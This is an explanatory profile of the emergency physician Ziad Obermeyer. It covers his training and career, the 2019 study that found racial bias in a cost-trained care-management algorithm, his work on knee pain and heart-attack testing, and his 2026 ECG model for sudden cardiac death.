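# Ziad Obermeyer: the career and work of an emergency physician who builds and tests medical AI

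## Medical training, emergency practice and the move from Harvard to Berkeley

Ziad Obermeyer is an American emergency physician and an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, School of Public Health. He uses machine learning (computer programs that find patterns in past records and apply them to new cases) to study how doctors decide whom to test, treat and send home. His best-known work is a 2019 study with the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and others, which found racial bias in an algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for extra care. In June 2026 he was lead author of a paper in *Nature* on predicting sudden cardiac death from electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity). He also co-founded Nightingale Open Science and Dandelion Health, which make hospital data available for research and development, and has testified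 before Congress about AI in health care.

### From the history of science to the emergency room

Obermeyer did not set out to be a doctor. A native of Beirut who grew up in Cambridge, Massachusetts, he took his first degree at Harvard College and then a Master of Philosophy in history and philosophy of science at the University of Cambridge in England, according to NBER's *Featured Researcher* (2024), a profile from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a large network of American economists. He then became a management consultant. At McKinsey & Company he advised pharmaceutical and global health clients in New Jersey, Geneva and Tokyo, as the health-research society AcademyHealth recounts in its biography of him. Medical school came after that. He graduated from Harvard Medical School in 2008 and spent the next four years as a resident in emergency medicine at Massachusetts General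 Hospital and Brigham and Women's Hospital, two Harvard teaching hospitals in Boston; Doximity, a professional network for doctors, gives the dates. (Residency is the supervised hospital work in which new American doctors learn a specialty.)

The residency seems to have given him both a profession he liked and a research problem. "I really, really liked being a doctor," he said in a podcast interview, which *Lessons For Biopharma from a Healthcare AI Pioneer* (Shaywitz, 2023) summarised for drug developers. But he found the decisions hard to live with. He told TIME that he would go home after a shift and think, "I should have kept that woman in the hospital." Emergency doctors make such choices many times a day, usually with little information. Obermeyer came to see medicine as "a series of prediction problems": what disease a patient has, how likely she is to get worse, how long she will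 live. He saw machine learning as a tool for those problems.

Obermeyer came to AI by an unusual route, through microeconomics. In the same interview, he described this as one of two ways for medical people to enter the field, the other being statistics. He thinks the methods of microeconomics suit data that people produce and that are "messy and error prone and driven by incentives". Hospital records fit that description well, since a diagnosis appears in them only if someone sought care, a test was ordered and someone had a reason to record the result.

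Obermeyer also holds that medical and technical knowledge should sit in a "single brain", although he concedes that training people this way "seems ridiculously inefficient". Shaywitz contrasts this with the view of Amy Abernethy, another physician, who prefers collaboration between specialists. Obermeyer's own publications don't fully support his view, at least if it means working alone. Harvard Medical School's faculty page, *Ziad Obermeyer*, lists six early papers, four of them co-authored with the Harvard economist David Cutler. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that somebody on the team has to understand both the patient and the data well enough to notice when the two don't match.

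### The NIH award and the Harvard years

In October 2012, just after his residency, Obermeyer won an Early Independence Award from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The award lets a few young scientists run their own projects without first spending the usual several years as postdoctoral researchers in someone else's laboratory. Applicants had to be within a year of finishing a doctorate or a clinical residency. NIH (2012) chose 14 that year and planned to spend up to $25.9 million on them over five years, or about $1.85 million each. *2020 NIH Director's Early Independence Awards Announced* (The ASCO Post, 2020) lists the terms of a later round as $250,000 a year in direct research costs for up to five years. Several of Obermeyer's biographies call the award the NIH's most prestigious for exceptional junior scientists, but the NIH did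 not rank it that way in its own announcement.

He proposed to find what predicts unexpected deaths in the United States and globally, to publish regular data on them, and eventually to test ways of preventing them. His work since then has recognisably followed this programme. In one of the early papers on the Harvard page, he used national insurance claims to study people who died soon after an emergency department had discharged them. In another, he and the physician and ethicist Ezekiel Emanuel discussed how big data and machine learning would affect clinical medicine. He also wrote about hospice care and hospital admissions during extreme heat, so prediction was not yet his only subject.

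He was by then an assistant professor at Harvard Medical School, and held that affiliation when the Society for Academic Emergency Medicine gave him its Young Investigator Award in 2015. He was one of three winners that year. (In SAEM's *Past Award Winners* the prize appears under its present name, the Amy H. Kaji Early Investigator Award.)

### When he moved, and whether he still sees patients

Obermeyer appears to have moved to Berkeley in 2018, though accounts of his career often date the move to 2020. On 18 September 2018, the data-analysis company GNS Healthcare (2018) announced that he had joined its advisory board and described him as an associate professor at Berkeley. The school's profile of him dates from July 2019, and the NBER profile of March 2024 dates his move to the West Coast to six years earlier.

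The later date probably reflects a change in his appointment. The National Academy of Medicine (2020) still gave his title as "acting associate professor" when it announced its new scholars, and the Harvard page lists the same title with an office address at Brigham and Women's. He may have kept some Harvard affiliation during those years, which would also explain why his assistant professorship there is usually dated 2014 to 2020. This is a guess from job titles, and the evidence that he moved in 2018 is much firmer.

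He practiced at teaching hospitals in Boston and later worked as an emergency doctor at the Tséhootsooí Medical Center in Fort Defiance, Arizona, in the Navajo Nation. American Cowboy magazine called the hospital the Navajo Nation's primary health care provider.

Sources disagree on whether he still practises. AcademyHealth and Harvard say he continues to work in underserved communities, and TIME said the same in 2023. The newest biography appears in *The Reinvention of Medicine with AI, and What That Means for Health Policy* (2026), a University of California, San Francisco notice for a talk that May. It uses the past tense, saying he practised emergency medicine for ten years and "is now building a new kind of medical practice" based on large-scale data collection and rapid experiments. The notice doesn't name the practice or say where it is.

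The newer account deserves more weight because at least some of the older texts are out of date. USC Schaeffer Institute's *Ziad Obermeyer, MD*, for instance, describes him as still practising but also lists a junior NBER rank that he held only until 2023. If TIME's information was current, he stopped emergency work between September 2023 and May 2026, and "ten years" is a round figure counted from the end of his residency. He still draws on the experience in public, and in December 2025 he spoke "as an emergency doctor" about sudden cardiac death at a House hearing, transcribed in House Oversight Committee's *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare* (2026).

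### Present posts and honours

As of May 2026, Obermeyer is an associate professor at Berkeley, one rank below full professor, and holds a named chair. UCSF lists the chair as Blue Cross of California Distinguished Professor, while the House transcript uses "Distinguished Associate Professor" and lists him in health policy and management. He is a founding member of the joint Berkeley–UCSF programme in Computational Precision Health, which applies computing to medical care, and has a joint faculty appointment there.

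NBER's *Ziad Obermeyer* lists him as a Research Associate, the bureau's senior rank, in its programmes on the economics of health and of ageing. He is also a Nonresident Senior Scholar at the Schaeffer Institute, a health policy centre at the University of Southern California. Some accounts add that he is Berkeley's associate dean for innovation and entrepreneurship, but this is unconfirmed. Neither the UCSF notice nor the House transcript mentions the post.

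His later honours follow the turn in his work from emergency medicine towards AI. In 2020 the National Academy of Medicine made him one of ten Emerging Leaders in Health and Medicine, a three-year programme that connects early- and mid-career people with the academy's members (separate from election to the academy). In 2022 he became an investigator of the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research organisation that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg fund. TIME put him on its first list of the 100 most influential people in AI, which Jacobs introduced on 7 September 2023 in *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*. The precision-medicine conference PMWC also gave him its Luminary Award for his work on racial bias in health-care algorithms.

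### How a prediction model is made

Nearly all of Obermeyer's research turns on how people build a prediction model and what they ask it to predict. The choice that troubled him in training will serve as an example. A patient in the emergency room feels somewhat better, and the doctor must either admit her or send her home. Suppose a hospital wants a program that estimates, for each such patient, the risk that going home will end badly. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

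The developers start with a table of, say, 100,000 past visits that ended with the patient going home, with one row per visit. Such a table is called a data frame, and Obermeyer thinks the real skill in data science is to take an abstract question and work out "what is the data frame that would answer this question". Most of the columns are inputs, which are facts the doctor could have known when making the decision, such as age, pulse, blood pressure, test results and earlier diagnoses. The developers have to leave out anything staff recorded later, because that information would not be available when the model makes a real prediction. One more column holds the label, the outcome that the model learns to predict. Here the label could be 1 if the patient came back to the same emergency room within seven days and 0 if she did not.

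The developers set aside 20,000 rows as held-out data, which they will not use to train the model. They should split the table by patient, not by visit, so that no patient appears in both the training and held-out data.

The model itself is a formula with adjustable numbers, sometimes a dozen and sometimes many millions, that turns the inputs for visit $i$ into a probability $p_i$. Training means adjusting those numbers until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. A common measure of misfit is

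$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the label and $n$ the number of training rows, here 80,000. If a patient did come back and the model had given her a probability of 0.9, her row adds about 0.1 to the sum. If the model had given her 0.1, the row adds 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore cost far more than mild ones, and the training software changes the numbers, step by step, in whatever direction lowers the average.

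A flexible enough model can get that average close to zero by, in effect, memorising the 80,000 rows, which is no help with the next patient through the door. This is why the developers need the held-out rows. They run the finished model on them and compare its predictions with what happened. One standard score is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random one who does not; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If 1,000 of the held-out visits led to a return and 19,000 did not, there are 19 million such pairs, and an AUC of 0.8 means that the model puts the right patient on top in 15.2 million of them. (The score is for this hospital's patients. Another hospital, with different patients and different machines, needs a test of its own.)

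Even if all of this goes well, the model can still be dangerous because of its label. The doctor wanted to know whether the patient would become seriously ill at home, but the hospital's table doesn't record that. A return within seven days is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and it misses some patients who become seriously ill and counts some who don't. A patient who dies at home, or who collapses and ends up in a different hospital, gets a label of 0, the same as someone who recovered. Someone with no car, or with an unpaid bill from the last visit, may stay home with a worsening infection, while someone who lives across the street returns to have a dressing changed. A model that learns from these labels will give low risk scores to the kind of people who seldom come back, however sick they are.

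The held-out test will not reveal the mistake, because its 20,000 rows have the same kind of label as the other 80,000. A model that is excellent at predicting returns will get an excellent score. To find the problem, somebody has to check the predictions against a second measure of how sick the patients were.

Developers use proxies anyway, mostly because the data is already available. The hospital has records of its own return visits, whereas deaths at home are in government records that somebody must request and match to patients. Shaywitz calls the use of medical cost as a proxy for medical need, the choice at issue in the 2019 study, "a common assumption of convenience". Replacing a proxy takes work, and the replacement will usually have faults too. Death within seven days, taken from death certificates, would be much closer to what the emergency doctor fears, but it is rare, so the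 model would have few cases to learn from. This measure would also count a patient who barely survived as a good result.

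## The work with Sendhil Mullainathan on biased labels in medicine

Obermeyer has done much of his work on faulty labels with Sendhil Mullainathan, a behavioural economist who was at Harvard when they began working together and had moved to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business by 2019. How they met is unclear. They were publishing together by 2015, when they and two co-authors, Jon Kleinberg and Jens Ludwig, wrote in the *American Economic Review* about policy decisions that depend mainly on a good forecast. (Whether to approve a drug depends on what the drug does to people. Whether to keep a patient overnight depends mostly on how likely she is to get worse.)

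Obermeyer's NIH award probably paid for part of his work with Mullainathan. *Are We Over-Testing?*, an early draft of their research on heart-attack testing, acknowledges an NIH grant whose number begins with DP5, the agency's code for Early Independence Awards. By 2024 the two were running a lab together, according to NBER.

Obermeyer brings medicine to the collaboration and Mullainathan brings economics, but their roles overlap. Mullainathan comes from a field where researchers are used to asking what behaviour, and whose incentives, produced a number. Obermeyer had learned microeconomics too, and their best-known paper credits both men with the design, the funding and the analysis.

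### What a medical record measures

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) set out the argument behind their later studies in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, a five-page article. They wrote that neither the label nor the inputs in health data are measured perfectly, and that models trained on such data can "reproduce and even magnify existing errors".

Economists call it moral hazard when insured people use more care because someone else is paying. A model trained on records of care may learn who uses a lot of it, and a hospital that follows the model will then send those people more. The model can also learn to repeat doctors' errors, because if doctors tend to miss a disease in some kinds of patient, the records show those patients as healthy.

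A little notation makes the problem exact. If we ignore false diagnoses, then for a patient with recorded facts $x$,

$$P(\text{diagnosis}\mid x)=P(\text{ill}\mid x)\times P(\text{diagnosis}\mid \text{ill},x)$$

The hospital wants to know how likely patients are to have a disease, but its records show only who has been diagnosed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the people in each of two neighbourhoods have diabetes, and that doctors have diagnosed 90% of the cases in the first and 60% in the second. A model trained perfectly on these records will estimate the risk at 9% in the first neighbourhood and 6% in the second, however many more records of the same kind it is given.

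### The 2019 study

Researchers outside a company can rarely test this kind of argument on a commercial product, because they can't see what went into it. In October 2019, Obermeyer and Mullainathan, with Brian Powers and Christine Vogeli, published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* in *Science*. It examined a commercial algorithm for which they had the inputs, the scores, the label its developers had chosen and data on the patients' later health.

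The algorithm helped health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Such programmes are expensive, so places are scarce. At the large academic hospital in the study, patients whose scores were above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. The hospital referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who decided whether they would benefit. Everyone else dropped out of consideration. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered roughly 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer used a lower figure of 150 million, 70 million of them scored by this one product, in a 2023 podcast interview, Commonwealth Fund's *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*

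The sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured and in the hospital's primary care under certain insurance contracts from 2013 to 2015. For each patient, the algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year.

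The authors then asked whether a given score meant the same state of health in both groups. Writing $H$ for health and $R$ for the risk score, an unbiased score would satisfy

$$E[H\mid R,\text{Black}]=E[H\mid R,\text{white}]$$

where $E$ means the average. It did not. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Laboratory results and vital signs agreed with the diagnoses. At the same score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. The gap in the standard blood test for diabetes was 0.6 percentage points, which the authors, using earlier research, translated into a 30% difference in mortality.

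When they ran the same comparison on cost, the label the algorithm was trained to predict, the bias almost vanished. Anyone who checked the algorithm against that label would therefore have passed it. At the median score, care for Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and care for white patients cost $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The explanation is that Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Holding the specific illnesses constant reduced the gap to $1,144. The raw averages hide this gap because Black patients cost more overall, at $8,442 against $7,540 for white patients. They were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, but their costs were not as much higher as their illnesses would suggest. They also had less inpatient surgery and fewer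 specialist visits, but more emergency visits and dialysis.

The authors had no direct test of why some insured patients got less care than others with the same illnesses, so they relied on earlier research. Poorer patients may lack transport, or be unable to leave a job or children for an appointment. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients have reason to trust the health system less. The strongest evidence they cited was a trial in Oakland that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those who saw a Black doctor took up significantly more preventive care.

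Suppose two women of 55 each have diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. One is white and sees a cardiologist and a kidney specialist regularly, and her care last year cost $31,000. The other is Black, has no car or paid leave, and skipped most of her specialist appointments, and her care cost $29,199. (The $1,801 gap is the study's average; the rest is invented.) The model, which isn't given either woman's race, correctly predicts that each will cost about the same again next year. If the cut-off for automatic entry is $30,000, the white woman gets a nurse, while the Black woman is only put on a list for her doctor to consider. To qualify automatically, she would have to become sick enough to raise her predicted cost by at least $801.

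### Changing the label

To estimate how much the bias mattered, Obermeyer, Mullainathan and their colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They swapped healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The swap used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which would not have been available to any model at the time of prediction. These are the study's most quoted numbers, and people often mistake them for the effect of repairing the algorithm.

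A second experiment is a better guide to what developers could achieve. Obermeyer, Mullainathan and their coauthors trained three new models on the hospital's data that differed only in the label, then tested them on held-out data. The table gives results for the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
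|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The new group accounted for less of the hospital's total spending, but for almost the same share of the avoidable costs that care management is supposed to prevent (18.2%, compared with 18.7% under the old label), so there was little financial reason to object to the change.

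Doctors at this hospital hardly corrected for the bias in the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the programme, against 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores. Obermeyer, Mullainathan and their colleagues credited doctors with undoing "a small part" of the bias, but by the paper's own statistical test the difference could easily be due to chance.

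### The company, the regulators and the playbook

The authors finished their analysis before contacting the manufacturer, which they did not name. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients across the country. It found that, at equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The authors and the company then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The authors planned to continue the collaboration unpaid. In 2023 Obermeyer said that the people he dealt with at the company "were genuinely motivated to fix it".

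The press identified the product as Impact Pro, which UnitedHealth Group sold through its Optum division. UnitedHealth's reply seems to have been cooler in public than in private. Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* quoted a company statement that the study had confirmed the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The model did predict cost well, but Obermeyer and his coauthors objected to its being designed for that purpose.

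The company argued more convincingly that the score was only one of many things a health system should consider, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, similarly asked whether the problem was the tool or how one academic medical centre used it. The company's own national analysis mostly settles the question about the tool, because it showed that the score was biased well beyond one hospital. Burghard may still be right about its use, since the evidence that doctors did little to correct the bias comes from a single site.

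Before that was settled, New York's financial services superintendent, Linda Lacewell, and its health commissioner, Howard Zucker, told UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019 to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. They called the results unlawful in New York "whether intentional or not".

In December the Democratic senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to the Federal Trade Commission, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, and five large health companies, including UnitedHealth. They asked the companies what algorithms they used and how they guarded against bias, and asked the commission to commit to investigating discriminatory algorithms, according to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Wyden's office.

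The publicity also brought in organisations that wanted their own algorithms checked. Obermeyer said in 2023 that all the cost-predicting algorithms at the insurers his group had worked with were biased, and that similar repairs worked there or could be expected to. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (June 2021), Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues turned their experience with "dozens of organizations" into a four-step procedure. As Medical Device Network summarised it, an organisation lists its algorithms, screens them for bias, adjusts or scraps the biased ones and sets up structures to prevent a recurrence. Mullainathan was a co-author, as was Emily Bembeneck, who said in UChicago News' *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups* that the playbook could also serve as a blueprint for regulation.

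According to accounts of Obermeyer's career, the *Science* paper won the American Society of Health Economists' Willard G. Manning Memorial Award in 2021 and the Financial Times's Responsible Business Education Award in 2022. The society may have split the Manning award, since ASHEcon (2021) lists Marcella Alsan's paper on the Oakland trial under that award.

### Training on patients' pain

In January 2021 Obermeyer and Mullainathan, with the computer scientist Emma Pierson and two others, published a study of knee pain in which they changed the label for a more ambitious purpose. Black Americans with arthritis report more knee pain than white Americans even when a radiologist gives their X-rays the same grade. Many researchers had inferred that the extra pain came from outside the knee, for instance from stress. The team considered whether it came instead from something in the knee that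 the grades didn't capture.

The usual scale, the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, runs from 0 to 4. According to Obermeyer in the Commonwealth Fund interview, it came from studies of coal miners in England in the 1940s and 1950s, all of them white men. Pierson's team trained a neural network mainly to predict from an X-ray how much pain the patient reported. The network also had to predict the radiologists' grades as a secondary task.

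The data covered 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it. The team trained the network on 2,877 of them and tested it on the other 1,295. On a 100-point pain scale, Black patients in the test group were 10.6 points worse off than the rest. Adjusting for the radiologists' grades reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grades explained 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's predictions instead reduced it to 6.1 points, so the predictions explained 43%. The predictions also explained more of the gaps by income (32% against 16%) and education (30% against 8%) than the grades did.

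The network predicted pain better than the grades did even among Black patients alone, so detecting race from the X-rays can't fully explain its performance. When the team removed all Black patients from the training data, the network explained about 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for networks trained on equally large but diverse samples.

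If surgeons used the network's score instead of the radiologists' grade, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for replacement would double from 11% to 22%. The team rightly called this part of the analysis speculative, since they had no evidence on whether the additional patients would benefit from surgery and did not know what in the X-rays the network was responding to. Its predictions accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades. Still, *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, a philosophical essay, singles out the study because the team built an algorithm specifically to remedy a health disparity.

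### What a better label leaves unrepaired

The two studies are strong evidence that the choice of label can create a large bias and that a different label can remove much of it. Obermeyer and colleagues concluded in 2019 that "label biases are fixable". That seems right, but only as a claim about the score.

The preferred label in the 2019 study, a count of chronic conditions, has the fault that Mullainathan and Obermeyer described in 2017. It counts only diagnosed conditions, and a patient who rarely sees a doctor will have fewer diagnoses. Black patients in the sample were sicker than white patients but had fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year against 4.94). If doctors missed more of Black patients' illnesses, the true gap in health was larger than the study reported, and a model trained on diagnoses would still rank some of these patients too low. Blood tests depend less on a doctor's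 judgment, but only people who get tested have results.

The inputs can also mislead, and changing the label won't fix that. Obermeyer gave an example in 2023 from work with Pierson and Anna Zink. A family history of breast cancer is a reason to screen a woman more closely. But "no family history" means less for a Black woman whose relatives had poor access to care, because their cancers may have gone undiagnosed. A model that doesn't include her race will treat the lack of a recorded history as a sign of lower risk. Obermeyer therefore opposes a blanket ban on using race in medical algorithms, although he thinks some race adjustments are harmful, such as those that assume Black patients have smaller lungs.

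In their 2019 study, Obermeyer, Mullainathan and their colleagues acknowledged that health systems assume the sickest patients gain the most from extra help, and that finding out who benefits is a harder question about cause and effect. They showed that a better label would put sicker people into the programme, but not that those people would do better as a result. Even with a better label, the $1,801 gap in care would remain for everyone outside the programme, and perhaps for many inside it.

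*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) makes a more radical objection, to the whole practice of deciding by prediction. It distinguishes software that applies a rule people have already made, as in welfare benefits, from software that derives the rule from past examples. The care-management algorithm is the second kind. No hospital adopted a policy of ranking patients below equally sick ones whose care cost more; the algorithm learned to do so from its training data. On this view, an algorithm trained on a better label would still take its rule from old records. Obermeyer's answer, in effect, is that a health system with more patients than places has to rank them somehow, and that it can check and correct a model. This is persuasive where someone does check the model.

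In 2023, most of the organisations Obermeyer had worked with did not even have a list of the algorithms they used, and nobody was responsible for them. When his group suggested making a list and measuring how each algorithm performed, the reaction everywhere was "Wow, that sounds like a lot of work." He still saw some progress within organisations, and expected law-enforcement interest in particular algorithms to help. In KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (23 June 2026), he and the host, Chip Kahn, discussed how far the industry had come since the 2019 study.

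## Predicting heart attacks and sudden cardiac death

In 2019, the same year as the bias study, Mullainathan and Obermeyer circulated *Diagnosing Physician Error*. They used an algorithm to examine whether emergency doctors test the right patients for heart attack. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in 2022.

### Wasted tests and missed heart attacks

The authors define a heart attack as a new blockage in the arteries that feed the heart. No test done in an emergency department can prove that a patient has one. An ECG can suggest one, as can a blood test for troponin, a protein that dying heart muscle releases. To confirm one, a cardiologist has to thread an instrument into the arteries and inject dye. This procedure, catheterisation, costs tens of thousands of dollars and occasionally causes a stroke or kidney failure. If the dye shows a blockage, the cardiologist can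 open it during the same procedure with a metal tube called a stent. A stress test, which monitors the heart during exercise, is cheaper and safer, but a patient who does badly on it still needs catheterisation.

A simplified version of the authors' model shows what counts as a mistake. Let $b$ be the true chance of a blockage, given everything the doctor can observe, and $t$ the level of risk at which a test is worth its cost. The doctor ought to test when $b>t$. But she has only her own estimate of the risk, $h$, and she may earn money from testing, which lowers her threshold by some amount $k$. She therefore tests when

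$$h>t-k$$

If a doctor estimates risk correctly ($h=b$), financial incentives lead her to test too many people, never too few. Patients who clearly needed a test and didn't get one are therefore evidence that doctors misjudge risk.

The data came from 246,265 emergency visits to a top-ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors ordered a stress test or catheterisation after 2.9% of visits, and 14.6% of those tests led to a stent or bypass surgery. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained a model to predict whether a test would lead to either treatment, using 16,405 variables available at the start of a visit.

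Wasted tests were fairly easy to find. In the held-out data, 1% of tested patients in the lowest tenth of predicted risk turned out to need treatment, compared with 55% in the highest tenth. Testing cost an average of $89,714 per year of life saved, below the usual American limit of $150,000, but the cost was $1,352,466 in the lowest-risk fifth and $46,017 in the highest-risk fifth. Applying the $150,000 limit patient by patient would have eliminated 62% of the tests.

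Missed heart attacks are harder to find, because the hospital has no test results for people it didn't test. Doctors tested only 38.3% of patients in the highest-risk group, but they may have had good reasons not to test the rest. They could see how a patient looked and read her ECG, information the model didn't have. If the model's predictions were right, testing the high-risk untested patients in the held-out data would have produced 2,738 positive results, while doctors had found 266 in total in that data. The authors considered this implausible. When they added ECGs to the model for the patients who had them, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients.

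So they counted deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and late diagnoses of heart damage among the untested patients in the next 30 days. Common emergency-medicine rules recommend considering a test when the risk of such events reaches 2%. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, so doctors were right about most of them. But it was 15.6% in the highest-risk group and 6.8% in the next.

Doctors might still have recognised the danger but decided that these patients were too frail for treatment. A doctor who suspects a heart attack will at least order an ECG, even for a frail patient, so the authors excluded everyone who had received one. Among the highest-risk patients who remained, 4.3% had one of these events within 30 days, still more than twice the threshold.

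The best evidence that more testing would have helped comes from a natural experiment. Some shifts at the hospital tested more patients than others, and patients don't choose who is on duty when they arrive. On average, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to health. For patients in the highest-risk group, it lowered the chance of dying within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. (This tells us nothing about patients whom no shift would have tested.)

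The number of patients the doctors missed is much less certain. Depending on the assumptions, the authors estimate that the hospital should have added tests equal to between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number it already did. They found the same two problems in 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients, though those records had no ECGs or blood results.

To find out what misleads doctors, Obermeyer and his coauthor built models of increasing complexity and compared them with both the doctors' testing decisions and the test results. The model that best matched the decisions used 49 variables, while the one that best matched the results used 224. Doctors gave roughly the right weight to the facts they used, but they neglected many small clues that together mattered a great deal. They also gave too much weight to striking symptoms and to those that fit the stereotype of a heart attack, so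 they ordered too many tests for patients with chest pain.

This part of the study is exploratory, but whatever the psychology, paying doctors to test less may not improve their choice of whom to test. On shifts with less testing, doctors avoided some wasted tests but also missed more of the patients who needed one.

### The trouble with ejection fraction

Implanted defibrillators, available since 1980, are an effective treatment for sudden cardiac death, but here too doctors must guess who will need one. They mostly choose patients whose ejection fraction, measured by ultrasound, is 35% or less. Two-thirds of the defibrillators implanted for this reason never deliver a life-saving shock. The measure also misses most of the people who die. In the Swedish data described below, fewer than half of the people who died suddenly had a measurement on record, and only about a third of those measurements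 were low.

In *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026) looked for a better predictor of sudden cardiac death in the ECG, a cheap and nearly universal test. They describe a 75-year-old woman who came to an emergency department after several spells of lightheadedness. Doctors found a dangerous heart rhythm, but her ejection fraction was normal and her arteries were clear. They scheduled her for a defibrillator, but she died before the appointment. The deep learning model would have put her in its high-risk group based on an ECG from a routine visit four months before she came to the emergency department.

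Training the model required records that linked ECGs to causes of death, which Obermeyer calls "incredibly hard to access" in a statement quoted by HCPLive (2026). His team got 441,614 ECGs from 2010 to 2016, linked to death certificates, from Halland, a region of Sweden with a public health system. The label was a death from a cardiac or ill-defined cause within a year of the ECG, either outside hospital or in the first 24 hours of a hospital stay. This label is a proxy for the fatal heart rhythms that defibrillators stop, because death certificates can't show whether one occurred.

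The team used an ordinary network, which Obermeyer called "a workhorse model everyone uses" in Scientific American's *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*. Besides the main label, the team trained it to tell sudden cardiac deaths from other deaths and to recognise a reduced ejection fraction.

### The lockbox

Before any analysis, the team set aside 40% of the patients in what they call a lockbox. They trained a first version of the model on 30% of patients, tested it on another 30% and submitted the paper to *Nature*. They retrained the model on the 60% they had already used, froze it and opened the lockbox only after the journal had provisionally accepted the paper.

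Held-out data gradually loses its value when researchers keep checking their score on it, because they tend to keep whatever changes improve the score and the model ends up fitted to the test. The lockbox prevented this, at some risk to the authors. In a letter that appears in the *Peer Review File*, Obermeyer told the editor that he would understand if the new results led the journal to reconsider. The AUC rose from 0.837 to 0.872, probably because the retrained model had about twice as much data.

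A standard American score for cardiovascular risk had an AUC of only 0.697 on the same patients. But cardiologists need a cutoff for high risk as well as a good ranking. The authors based theirs on six earlier trials of defibrillators, in which the typical untreated group had a sudden death rate of 4.9%. They chose the largest high-risk group whose rate was above 4.9% even at the low end of its margin of error.

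This group made up 2.2% of ECGs from patients under 80 without defibrillators, and 7.0% of the group's ECGs were followed by sudden cardiac death within a year (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 9.5%). ECGs from patients with reduced ejection fraction made up 1.9%, and 4.6% of those were followed by sudden cardiac death within a year. The two groups overlapped very little.

| Group in the Swedish lockbox | Sudden cardiac death within a year |
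|---|---|
| High-risk ECG and reduced ejection fraction | 10.7% |
| High-risk ECG, ejection fraction normal or unknown | 6.4% |
| Reduced ejection fraction, ECG not high-risk | 3.4% |

Ejection fraction, the standard test, had not identified 86.1% of the model's high-risk group as high-risk. That figure slightly overstates the model's advantage, because only 22.5% of the whole sample had their ejection fraction measured. Still, the rate of sudden cardiac death was also 6.4% among high-risk patients whose measured ejection fraction was normal.

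### How many deaths the model finds

Suppose the model is run on 10,000 ECGs from patients like these. It flags about 220, of which about 15 are followed by sudden cardiac death within a year, compared with about 60 of the full 10,000. Sudden death is therefore more than ten times as common in the flagged group as in the full group, but the model misses about 45 of the 60 deaths, and about 205 of the flagged ECGs are not followed by a sudden death that year. Using reduced ejection fraction instead would flag about 190 ECGs and identify about 9 of the deaths.

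These figures are approximate. They come from rounded percentages, and the margin of error on the 7.0% alone would allow from 11 to 21 deaths among the flagged ECGs. They also count ECGs rather than patients. The 711 ECGs in the lockbox sample that preceded a sudden cardiac death came from only 143 patients.

In the version of the paper that the referees saw, a direct comparison shows a smaller gap, with the model catching 20.4% of the deaths and ejection fraction catching 18.1%. The case for the model therefore rests more on its catching deaths that ejection fraction misses than on its catching more deaths overall. The main results also leave out patients aged 80 and over, who accounted for about three-quarters of the sudden cardiac deaths in the data. The authors excluded them because older patients have more complications from surgery and are more likely to die of something else.

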